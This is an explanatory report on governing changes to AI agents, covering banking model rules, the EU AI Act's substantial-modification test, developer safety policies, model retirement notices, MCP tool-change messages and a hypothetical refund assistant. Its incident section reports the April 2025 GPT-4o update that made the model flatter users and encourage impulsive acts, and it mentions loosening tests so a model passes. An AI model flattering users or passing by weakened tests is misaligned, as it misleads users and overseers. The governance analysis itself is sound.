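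The regulation also bans banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones, and a bank that is unsure how to classify a change must choose the highest class that might apply. But the ban on splitting applies only to parts of a single change. Five unrelated changes that each lowered the mortgage figure by 4% would together lower it by more than 18%, and the bank could report each of them afterwards if none was on the lists.

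Supervisors have found that this system sends them too many changes. After ten years of experience, the European Banking Authority concluded that the volume of requests had delayed improvements to models and left supervisors less time to investigate problems they had found themselves. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) would reduce the number of changes that need permission.

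Under the draft, many changes that now need permission would need only notification unless they passed a threshold. These include recalibrating a model after improving its data and, in most cases, adding a new risk factor. A bank would still need permission for a fundamental redesign, such as replacing a simple linear model with a neural network, whatever its effect on capital. The same would apply to a fundamental change in how far a model relies on human judgment, which is close to the retailer's decision to stop asking employees about small refunds.

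Under the draft, a bank must also notify the supervisor before making its validation clearly more lenient, for instance by removing a test or lowering a pass mark, but it can give notice of stricter tests after introducing them. Organisations with AI agents would benefit from a similar rule. Without one, a team whose new model fails the old tests might loosen them, and the manifest would show only that the model had passed.

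The 2014 regulation applies until the Commission adopts the amendments. Some market-risk models have had their own rules since 3 November 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ* (2025).

### How financial regulators treat agents

US bank regulators have a principle that fits the refund assistant well, but they do not apply it to agents. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. When a bank extends a model's use beyond its original application, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, describes sound practice as considering further analysis of the new use and its limitations, and reviewing the existing controls. This would have been good advice for a bank running the refund assistant when it introduced automatic refunds. The model had not changed, but the bank would have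 been using its recommendations for something new.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Even for conventional models, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. Its definition of a model also excludes simple rule-based software, so a setting that pays every recommended refund under €50 probably would not count as a model on its own.

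The agencies still expect each bank to determine suitable controls for systems outside the guidance through its own risk management. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, adds that the agencies plan to request information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. For now, a US bank might analyse a credit model carefully before using it for a new type of loan, but put its agents through whatever process it has chosen for them.

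The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, the requirements for oversight and risk management systems start on 7 October 2027, and those for life-cycle controls and capability start a year later.

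The Edge Singapore reported that MAS's draft of November 2025 listed change management among the areas in which institutions should have "robust controls". The controls were to be proportionate to the risk of each use of AI, which suggests graded review but does not prescribe particular classes. If change management belongs to the life-cycle controls, as seems likely, institutions have until October 2028 to put it in place. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) describes a practical handbook, written by financial institutions and other industry partners, that covers agents as well as older kinds of AI.

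### Three tiers from a cloud supplier

Some suppliers already sort changes to agents by risk. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells tools for building and running agents, recommends three tiers in *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*.

| Tier | Changes | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Minor changes to prompt wording; logging settings | Automated tests |
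| Medium risk | New tool integrations; structural changes to prompts; model parameters | Automated tests and review by a colleague |
| High risk | More autonomy; new categories of tool; new models; changes to guardrails | Automated tests and approval by several people, including the technical lead and the business owner |

This scheme's main strength is that it treats an increase in autonomy as high risk even when the code change is small. The automatic refunds would be in the top tier even though an engineer introduced them by changing one setting. Every change must pass the automated tests before a person looks at it, so reviewers do not waste time on versions that do not work.

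The tiers are less clear about where changes to the assistant's authority belong. Raising a refund limit adds no tool and arguably leaves the assistant at the same level of autonomy, so it would reach the top tier only if the team regarded the limit as a guardrail. Putting wording changes in the low tier also somewhat understates their risk, since a one-word edit from "may refund" to "should refund" could cost the retailer a lot of money.

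The choice of approvers is a bigger weakness. The retailer's head of customer service was the assistant's business owner and had also asked for automatic refunds. Under AWS's minimum set of approvers, she and the technical lead could have approved her own request. A retailer that used these tiers should add an approver who gains nothing from the change, such as a risk reviewer.

When an approver does not respond, AWS suggests approving low-risk changes automatically after a time limit and sending riskier ones to a deputy. If high-risk changes also went ahead whenever the approver was away, the approval request would only be a notification.

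### The evidence against outside approval

Research on software teams provides the best objection to all this. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a programme now at Google, surveys people who build and run software about how their teams work, how quickly they deliver changes, how often those changes fail and how long it takes to restore service.

*Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, used DORA's early surveys to show that teams needing outside approval for changes, such as from a manager or a change board, delivered less often, took longer to deliver and recovered more slowly from failures. Their rate of failed changes was no lower. DORA's 2019 State of DevOps report found that respondents who needed this kind of approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the group with the worst delivery performance. DORA recommends review by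 colleagues, supported by automated tests.

These correlations come from people's accounts of their own workplaces, so they do not show that outside approval made the teams worse. A company might set up a change board because its releases keep failing, or because a failure in its systems would be unusually damaging. The 2.6 figure also partly reflects how DORA defines performance, which includes the speed and frequency of releases. A team that has to wait for approval will almost inevitably score lower on both.

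More importantly for agents, DORA studied whether software keeps working. It counts a change as a failure if, for example, the change degrades the service and the team has to fix it or roll it back. The retailer's automatic refunds would count as a success by that measure, because the new setting did what the engineer intended and nothing crashed. The surveys did not cover whether outside approval stops a team from giving a system authority that nobody agreed to, and both publications predate today's agents.

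The findings are still a good reason not to send every change to a board. Experience in banking supports them, since the European Banking Authority found that too many approvals delayed improvements and took up supervisors' time. AWS warns that people bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies. An organisation that wants its approver to examine automatic refunds properly should not also ask her to review minor changes such as button colours.

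Graded review addresses much of the objection. Colleagues and automated tests check most changes, as DORA recommends, and the outside approver sees only those that affect the agent's authority or autonomy, or the evidence behind the approval. An outsider may have little to add on whether a bug fix will work, but the team that built the assistant has no special right to decide whether it should be allowed to pay customers by itself, because that is a decision about risk.

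This reply is plausible, but neither DORA's surveys nor the regulators' documents test it. A test would compare organisations that grade their reviews with similar ones that do not, and would count unapproved extensions as well as failed releases. The reply also assumes that teams sort their changes honestly. The bank rules partly guard against dishonest sorting by putting doubtful changes in the highest class and by letting the supervisor use the two-month notice period to reclassify a change as material.

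### Sorting the five refund changes

The retailer had no classes when its engineers closed the five tickets. If it had adopted the four described above, it could have sorted the tickets like this:

| Ticket | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Apply" button | Notified, before release | The assistant gains no authority, but staff may check refunds less carefully |
| 2. Own payment credential | New approval | The approval ruled out access to payments |
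| 3. Automatic refunds under €50 | New approval | Nobody decides these refunds any more |
| 4. Limit raised to €250 | Approved in advance up to a stated limit; new approval above it | The first rises are predictable and the retailer can test them |
| 5. New model | Approved in advance if it passes agreed tests; otherwise new approval | The supplier will retire the old model sooner or later |

Advance notice of the button would let the approver ask for a test with planted errors. Notice after the release would be less useful, because staff would already be used to clicking it.

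A change's class depends on how the engineer solves the problem. In this case, the engineer was fixing a button that failed when an employee's session expired. Asking the employee to log in again or giving the assistant its own credential for payments would each have fixed it, but only the credential needed a new approval.

The FDA's caution about new uses suggests that the approver would have been wrong to agree to automatic refunds when she approved the advisory version. The retailer then had no evidence of how customers would behave once they realised that no employee was checking. She could have listed the evidence she would want to see, which would have made the later review faster, but she should have kept the decision for herself.

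The last two tickets would both have needed a new approval, because advance approval requires a plan and the retailer had none. When approving automatic refunds, the approver could have added a plan with the FDA's three parts. The plan might let the team raise the refund limit to at most €100 and replace the model when the supplier retires it. Before each increase, someone outside the team would check 300 of the assistant's recommendations for refunds between the old and new limits, such as €50 and €75. Employees would still be deciding those refunds, and at least 98% of the recommendations would have to be correct. The limit on the assistant's total daily refunds would stay the same. The impact assessment would estimate the loss if the tests missed a fault.

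Under this plan, the team could have raised the limit to €75 and then to €100 without asking for approval again. The rise to €150 would have gone to the approver, who could have refused it or set a new range with new tests.

The new model would have to do at least as well as the one the approver originally accepted for automatic refunds, both on ordinary cases and on conversations where customers try to talk it into paying. If it failed, the engineer would need a new approval, or could have the assistant go back to only recommending refunds while looking for another model. The supplier's retirement date would still be inconvenient, but the engineer would know long before then which tests the replacement had to pass.

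## What AI law and AI developers treat as a significant change

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has its own test for which changes need a new assessment. The test applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The refund assistant would probably not be high-risk, but software that filters job applications usually is.

The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. A company that builds an agent for its own staff is both. Before a high-risk system goes into use, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, accuracy and human oversight.

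### The test for a substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July but left this definition alone. As the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, a change to a system already on the market or in service has to meet two conditions:

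- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

*Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the current deployer uses the system. *Recital 128*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, says that changing the operating system or software architecture can require a new assessment. Replacing an agent's language model would plausibly count too, since the agent's accuracy depends on the model.

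A provider can avoid a new assessment by planning for a change, much as a medical device manufacturer can with an FDA plan. The recital gives the example of a system that keeps learning in use. Changes in how the system performs its functions don't require a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start.

But the FDA has to authorise a manufacturer's plan, whereas the provider of a hiring system carries out the conformity assessment itself. Of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, only biometric systems can currently involve an outside assessment body. The provider of a hiring system therefore decides which changes count as planned, whether a change is substantial and whether the new version passes. It does not need the authorities' agreement first, although they can examine its reasoning later.

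The definition handles a series of small changes better, because it compares a change with the initial assessment rather than with the previous version. Ten minor changes should therefore count together if they jointly affect compliance. A provider could argue that the definition refers to "a change" in the singular and that none of the ten was substantial. A regulator would have good reason to reject that reading, since it would make the requirement easy to avoid.

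### The new dates and the position of older systems

These duties do not yet apply to hiring software. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was the lack of technical standards. Providers that follow such standards are presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

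The Act will apply to systems that reach the market before these dates only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". According to the Omnibus, what counts is the date the first unit reached the market, so a supplier that lawfully sold one copy of a hiring system in November 2027 could keep selling the same model for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

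It is unclear whether "significant changes in their designs" means the same as "substantial modification". Recital 177 of the original Act treats the two as equivalent in substance. But if an employer turned on automatic rejection in an old system by changing a setting, the supplier could argue that the system's design had not changed. That would be a poor result for applicants, because the system's authority would have changed greatly.

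Suppliers have an incentive to launch before the deadline and then leave the design unchanged. That would be difficult for a supplier whose agent depends on another company's model, because the supplier will have to replace the model when that company retires it. If the replacement counts as a significant change, the supplier loses the concession.

### A hiring assistant that starts rejecting applicants

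Suppose an employer buys a newly launched hiring assistant from a software supplier in 2028. Annex III covers recruitment, including systems used "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", as quoted by Ropes & Gray. The assistant at first prepares files for a recruiter, then gains three new functions.

| What the assistant does | Main provisions | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
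| Puts CVs into a common format and flags missing documents | Article 6(3) | Exempt; the supplier documents why |
| Summarises each applicant's strengths and weaknesses | Article 6(3) and its exception for profiling | Probably high-risk |
| Ranks applicants for the recruiter | Annex III; Article 25(1)(c) if the employer makes the change | High-risk; needs its first conformity assessment, if it has not had one |
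| Rejects applicants itself | Articles 3(23) and 43(4); Article 25(1)(b) if the employer makes the change | Probably a substantial modification; needs a new assessment |

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing a decision. The system must also either perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already done, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepare for an assessment. Freshfields cites converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, so putting CVs into a common format should qualify. The text in the European Commission's *Article 6* still requires the supplier to register the system and to document its assessment before the system goes on the market.

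The summaries are harder to classify because the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects, such as performance at work. Copying job titles and dates into a table isn't profiling, but writing that an applicant "lacks leadership experience" arguably is, even if a recruiter reads the summary and makes the decision.

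The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret Article 6, which helps with the early steps. The Commission published them on 19 May, after missing the Act's deadline of 2 February, and took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines are not binding, but regulators are likely to start from them.

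Several law firms read the draft as strict. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes that the employment category includes CV filtering and covers freelancers as well as employees.

The draft also addresses attempts to keep the exemption by splitting a system into parts. The supplier could divide the assistant into three agents that extract facts from CVs, compare them with the job advert and draft a recommendation, and call each agent preparatory. Freshfields explains that a component can stay outside the high-risk classification only if it is genuinely separable, is strictly procedural or preparatory, and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. The three agents would therefore probably be high-risk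 together.

It is much harder to argue that an assistant that ranks applicants is not high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists automated job matching and ranking tools as high-risk. In another example, the Commission describes a system that scores applicants' answers and produces a ranking that determines who gets an interview, and concludes that no exemption applies. If the supplier had treated the assistant as exempt until it began ranking applicants, the assistant would need its first conformity assessment, not a new one under Article 43(4).

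### When the employer becomes the provider

Responsibility for that assessment depends on who made the change. If the supplier released ranking as an upgrade, the supplier must carry it out. But under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer that instructs a general office assistant to rank applicants could therefore become a provider without writing any code.

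The employer could argue that it had not changed the purpose. The Act defines the intended purpose by what the supplier states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the brochure advertised ranking, ranking was part of the purpose from the start, and the supplier should have assessed it. The employer's argument would be weak if the instructions said "for formatting CVs only". Anyone approving such an agent should keep a dated copy of the supplier's documents with the manifest.

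Once the employer becomes the provider, the original supplier is no longer the provider of that system but must help the employer. Under the Omnibus, this help includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The Omnibus also allows fines for failing to comply. However, a supplier does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. The employer could then have all the provider's duties without the documents it needs to fulfil them.

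Automatic rejection matters most to the applicants, but it does not change the assistant's legal class, because the ranking tool was already high-risk. It may still be a substantial modification. If the supplier's assessment described a ranking that a recruiter reviews, removing the recruiter changes both the purpose and the arrangements for human oversight. An employer that makes this change on its own becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(b) and has to carry out a new assessment, even if nobody else uses its version.

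A supplier could have prepared for this step if its initial assessment had tested the automatic rejection of applicants who lack a legally required driving licence. Turning that function on later would then not be a substantial modification. Stating only that the assistant "may become more automated" would probably not be enough, although the definition does not specify how detailed a plan must be. The stated purpose can also be too vague to settle whether a change is substantial. "Screening applicants" might cover both ranking and rejection, and the answer would then depend on whether the change affected human oversight.

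The employer might also point out that the ranking had in effect already rejected everyone whose application the recruiter never read. This is a fair criticism of the ranking, but a weak defence of automatic rejection unless the original assessment took into account that no person would read most applications. The employer would also need to check data protection law separately, since even the earlier ranking may count as an automated decision under the SCHUFA judgment.

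### When AI developers reassess their models

The companies that build the models behind AI agents have their own rules about when to reassess an upgrade. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish policies on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. They revise these policies often, so a customer should check the date of any version it relies on.

All three companies treat capability gains as a significant change. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 calls for a further assessment if a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers both systems that substantially advance the frontier and minor updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable.

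In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set numerical thresholds for a significant change. It required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with gains in efficiency, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Under the second threshold, a series of small improvements could together trigger an assessment. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version built around risk reports, due every three to six months.

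OpenAI's framework deals most directly with new tools and wider deployment. It requires another review when OpenAI changes how it offers a model so significantly that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Such changes can include letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights or adding significant features. This test is similar to Shajari's question of whether evidence still applies. Under the other two policies, a new tool can also count as a significant change if it makes the model noticeably more capable.

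Internal use can also trigger a safety review, because a model can cause harm inside the company that built it. OpenAI reviews significant agents that it uses only internally if they substantially advance the frontier of AI capability. In 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research.

### What the EU code and California's law add

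The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out more detailed duties, though its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Developers that sign the code give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification, such as further training, access to new tools or a serious incident. If the developer is making the change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change.

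A developer must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as a suitable comparison model. Combining scheduled updates with updates triggered by specific events is sensible, since each can catch changes that the other misses.

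The Code also requires developers to make somebody responsible for these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four kinds of responsibility: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. All four belong to the developer, and none includes approving what a customer does with the model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in the report, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

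SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a change qualifies. Developers can revise their tests as the technology changes, but they can also choose tests that their own updates rarely meet. Publication partly addresses this problem, because outsiders can compare the tests and criticise lax ones.

### Why a developer's review does not renew a customer's approval

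Neither the companies' policies nor these rules address whether an employer should let a model reject job applicants. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An assistant that wrongly rejected 400 nurses because they had taken career breaks would fall far below that threshold, but it could easily be the most harmful system the employer runs.

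The two kinds of review can also happen at different times. When the employer switches from ranking applicants to rejecting them, the model stays the same, so the developer has no reason to reassess it and may never learn of the change. When the developer releases a new model, it may find no increase in severe risks and publish a favourable report, but the employer still doesn't know whether the new model treats career breaks the same way the old one did.

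There is still a good argument for relying on the developer's work. A typical employer lacks the expertise and access to test whether a model can evade oversight or help with a cyberattack, and it would be wasteful for thousands of customers to repeat the same tests. The developer's report may also describe intended uses, restrictions and known weaknesses that an approver would otherwise miss. Article 25(4) of the AI Act implies some reliance of this kind, since it requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs.

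But the developer did not test the model with the employer's instructions, tools or applicants, and a model's behaviour can depend on all of them. The developer also has a commercial interest in releasing the upgrade, and it usually decides whether a change is large enough to require reassessment. An update it considers minor might therefore reach customers without a new report.

Relying on the developer's evidence is easier to justify for risks that come from the model itself than for questions about a particular workflow. An approver at the employer could reasonably accept the developer's evidence about cyberattacks and file it with the model's entry in the manifest. She should still ask for the new model's results on several hundred past applications, including a good number from people with career breaks, before she lets the model reject anyone.

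## Telling the right people that an agent has changed

An approver can ask for new test results only if she knows that the agent has changed. Change notification means sending a particular person or team a message about a change that affects their responsibilities. A log records the change but isn't sent to anyone, and a release note reaches only the people who look for it. Unlike a request for approval, a notification alone doesn't make the change wait for the recipient's answer.

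The retailer's ticket system recorded all five changes to the refund assistant, and the approver could have checked it at any time. She had no reason to, because she believed the assistant still only made recommendations.

### One model retirement, from supplier to customer

On 14 April 2026 Anthropic told developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 15 June, according to its *Model deprecations*. Make, a platform on which companies build automated workflows, then warned its own customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using either model would fail after that date. It told them to choose a supported model and suggested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the replacement for Sonnet 4.

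Suppose the refund assistant had run on Make. An engineer reads the notice, selects the new model, tries a few refunds and closes the ticket because the workflow runs. Neither supplier could have told the approver, because they don't know who she is. She will hear about the new model only if the engineer realises that her approval relied on tests of the old one. The employees who read the recommendations and the customers who receive the refunds will probably learn of the change only if the refunds start to look odd.

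The engineer is the person most likely not to pass on news of a change, which then never reaches the approver. Anthropic and Make have a commercial reason to report it, since a customer whose workflow breaks may leave. The engineer has no such reason, and may expect a long review if he mentions the change. News of the expanded MCAS stopped at a similar point inside the FAA.

A model provider's retirement notice may not reach every customer. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own developer service, but advises customers on cloud platforms to check the retirement dates themselves instead of relying on an email. Some of those platforms, including Amazon Bedrock, set their own dates.

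### Retirement notices and silent replacements

A dated model version gives an organisation something stable to approve, and the organisation learns from the retirement notice when that version will be withdrawn. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give only about two weeks for previews. It can also give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026 it announced the shutdown of versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January, three months later, and its list of retirements gives no reason for the shorter period.

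OpenAI also publishes shutdown dates in machine-readable form. The retailer could automatically check them every night and open a ticket for the approver without going through the engineer.

When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, which is inconvenient but forces somebody to look. Google sometimes replaces the model instead. On 8 October 2026, Google announced in its changelog that it had deprecated gemini-3.7-flash, released eight weeks earlier, and was automatically sending requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. The changelog contains no earlier warning, though Google may have contacted customers in other ways. A customer's workflow would have continued without an error, and its manifest would still have listed the old model. An approver should prefer a failed request to an automatic replacement, provided that employees can take over while somebody fixes the workflow.

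Notices can also leave out which names they cover, so an engineer could switch from a dated name to an undated one without knowing that both are being retired. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer asked whether the undated name "gpt-5-mini" would still work after the dated version was retired, and which model it would then point to. OpenAI's list now includes both names. Anthropic's notice for Claude Opus 4.5 also states that the retirement covers the undated name.

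### MCP's message that a tool list has changed

Tool suppliers can announce changes through MCP itself. The current version of the standard dates from 28 July 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next. The message passes between the supplier's server and the client, the part of the harness that connects to it:

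1. The server declares that it can report changes to its tools.
2. The client opens a stream to the server and lists the kinds of change it wants to hear about.
3. The server confirms which of these it will report.
4. When the list of tools changes, the server should send a message.
5. The client treats its saved copy of the list as out of date, and should fetch the new one when it next needs it.

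Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) prohibits servers from sending any type of message the client has not requested, so a client that doesn't request change notifications won't receive them. Under older versions, a server could send them unprompted, according to Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolListChangedNotificationParams*. Sending them is strongly recommended but not required, and some developers have had to add support for them later. GitLab's *Implement MCP List Changed Notification handler endpoint* is a work item for adding that support to GitLab's own server.

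In the official Python code, which Model Context Protocol's *subscriptions* documents, the message carries an identifier for the stream but no information about which tool changed or how. The documentation for the protocol's TypeScript code gives an example in which a developer changes a tool's description from "Run the weekly report" to "Run the weekly report and email it", and then disables the tool. The server sends the same message both times, and would send it again if the developer corrected a typo. To find out that the report now goes out by email, somebody has to compare the new list of tools with the old one, so the client must have kept the old one.

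Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) recommends that a client fetch the new list when it receives the message, but does not require it. In *MCP*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user described a test server that started with one tool and added a second. Cursor's command-line agent ignored the message, and the new tool was unavailable until the user restarted the session. The user reported the same behaviour in Claude Code.

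Developers understandably regard this as a bug. But a client that works properly is more worrying for an approver, because it can give the agent a new tool moments after the supplier adds it. Even a client that never asks for the messages will pick up the tool eventually, because servers attach a time to each list, such as five minutes, after which the client should fetch a fresh copy before using the list again.

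The rules for these messages do not require anyone to tell a person. But the Model Context Protocol's page on tools recommends that applications show users which tools the model can use and ask them to confirm operations. That could help an employee watching the screen, but not an approver in another department.

MCP's message therefore notifies only software, and the organisation has to build the step that notifies people. Its harness could save each tool list, compare it with the next one and send the differences to a named person. It should also make the comparison every time it reconnects because, according to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions*, a server does not store messages for a client whose connection has dropped.

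### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, its monitoring and users' feedback had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) reports that the withdrawal followed widespread complaints.

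OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the effect to be "fairly subtle", and its release notes gave too little detail about the changes. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them rewarded the model during training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the training signal that limited flattery. Separate notices would therefore have presented each change as an improvement.

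The people at OpenAI who were deciding whether to release the update knew that some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, so OpenAI released it. The company had no test for sycophancy that could have backed up the testers' impression. Better internal notification would not have helped much, since the decision-makers already had the warning and gave it too little weight.

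OpenAI promised to communicate proactively about updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations. Later in the same post, it promised only to try to communicate subtle changes that can meaningfully affect how people interact with ChatGPT. That wording leaves OpenAI to judge which changes matter, and it had just misjudged this one. OpenAI didn't promise advance notice or a message to anyone in particular in either passage, so a customer may get only a better release note.

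### Three changes to Claude Code

The problems with Claude Code lasted much longer. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on 23 April 2026, traced users' complaints to three changes.

| Date of change | What changed | Notice to users | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which affects how long the model thinks, from high to medium to reduce delays | A message in the product explained why | 7 April, after 34 days |
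| 26 March | Claude Code began clearing the model's earlier reasoning when a user returned after an hour; a bug made it do so on every later turn as well | Anthropic mentions none | 10 April, after 15 days |
| 16 April | A new instruction limited the length of the model's answers | Anthropic mentions none | 20 April, after 4 days |

Users noticed the problems before Anthropic understood the cause. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its own use and tests did not reproduce the problems. The changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a vague general decline. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find it. The limit on length had passed weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests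 later showed a 3% drop in performance.

Anthropic's full explanation came 50 days after the first change. Nolan (2026) was already reporting on the complaints by 14 April, in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Fortune (2026) found that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response and that several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. The company says it never intentionally makes its models worse.

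The model names stayed the same, so a manifest that recorded only the model would have shown no change. One that included the effort setting and the system prompt would have revealed the first and third changes, but few customers would have known to look for an instruction about the length of answers.

Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release changes gradually if they might make the model less capable. It also created an account on X to explain product decisions, and said it would post the same updates on GitHub. Engineers may well follow these channels, but an approver in a risk department probably won't, so someone on the team has to tell her about anything that affects her approval.

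### A notice for the refund assistant

The best published example of a change notice may be one that Google wrote for programmers. When Google replaced a version of its Antigravity agent on 17 September 2026, it listed seven functions with the old and new tools side by side, and marked the two that had not changed. It also told one group of customers that they only had to update the agent's name.

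An approver needs the same kind of comparison, but of authority. The retailer's engineer could have sent her this before turning on automatic refunds:

| Item | Notice |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Automatic refunds under €50, from 23 November |
| What the assistant could do under the approval | Recommend refunds. An employee decides each one. |
| What it will be able to do | Issue refunds under €50 by itself. Employees still decide the rest. |
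| Most it can pay out unchecked | Just under €50 per refund. There is no daily limit. |
| Earlier changes not yet approved | The assistant has had its own write access to payments since June. |
| Approval affected | The approval of 1 February, which requires a person to decide every refund |
| Evidence | Staff accept nearly every small recommendation. Nobody has tested whether they notice wrong ones. |
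| Who must answer | The risk reviewer, or her deputy if she is away |
| Answer by | 16 November |
| If nobody answers | The setting stays off, and employees keep deciding every refund. |

Because this change needs a new approval, the notice also serves as the request for it. Its second line describes the approved baseline, not the assistant as it was the week before. To fill in that line, an engineer would have had to look up the approval, and would probably have discovered that an earlier ticket had already gone beyond it. Filling in the line about unchecked payments would have revealed that the daily limit was missing.

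The last line is harder to write if the change has already happened, as when a supplier replaces a model overnight. The retailer can't keep the old model, but it can decide that the assistant will go back to recommending refunds if nobody has approved the new model by the deadline.

Other people need less detail. Customer service staff should know the date of the change and the €50 limit, since small refunds will disappear from their screens and customers will still ask about them. Customers should know that software decides some refunds and how to reach a person. The retailer could reasonably keep the exact limit private, because fraudsters could use it to work out which claims nobody reads.

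Notices also have to reach the team that runs the agent. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* recommends keeping a record of which business processes each agent serves, so that the agent's owner is told when one of those processes changes. If the finance department shortened its period for cancelling mistaken refunds, the assistant's owner would know to check whether the assistant was approved on the basis of the longer period.

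### Do more notices mean less attention?

People who receive too many notices may stop reading them. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's experiment in which testers caught fewer planted commands as a session went on. The effect may be smaller for notices, because an approver can read them when she has time, whereas permission requests interrupt people's work. Testers also missed most of the commands even early in a session, so sending fewer notices would not by itself make people read them carefully.

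The change to Claude Code's reasoning effort is weaker evidence. After users complained, Anthropic added notices at start-up and a more visible way to change the setting, but most users stayed on medium. They may have ignored the notices or been happy with faster answers. Either way, the default determined what most of them got, so the line in a notice about what happens if nobody answers deserves care.

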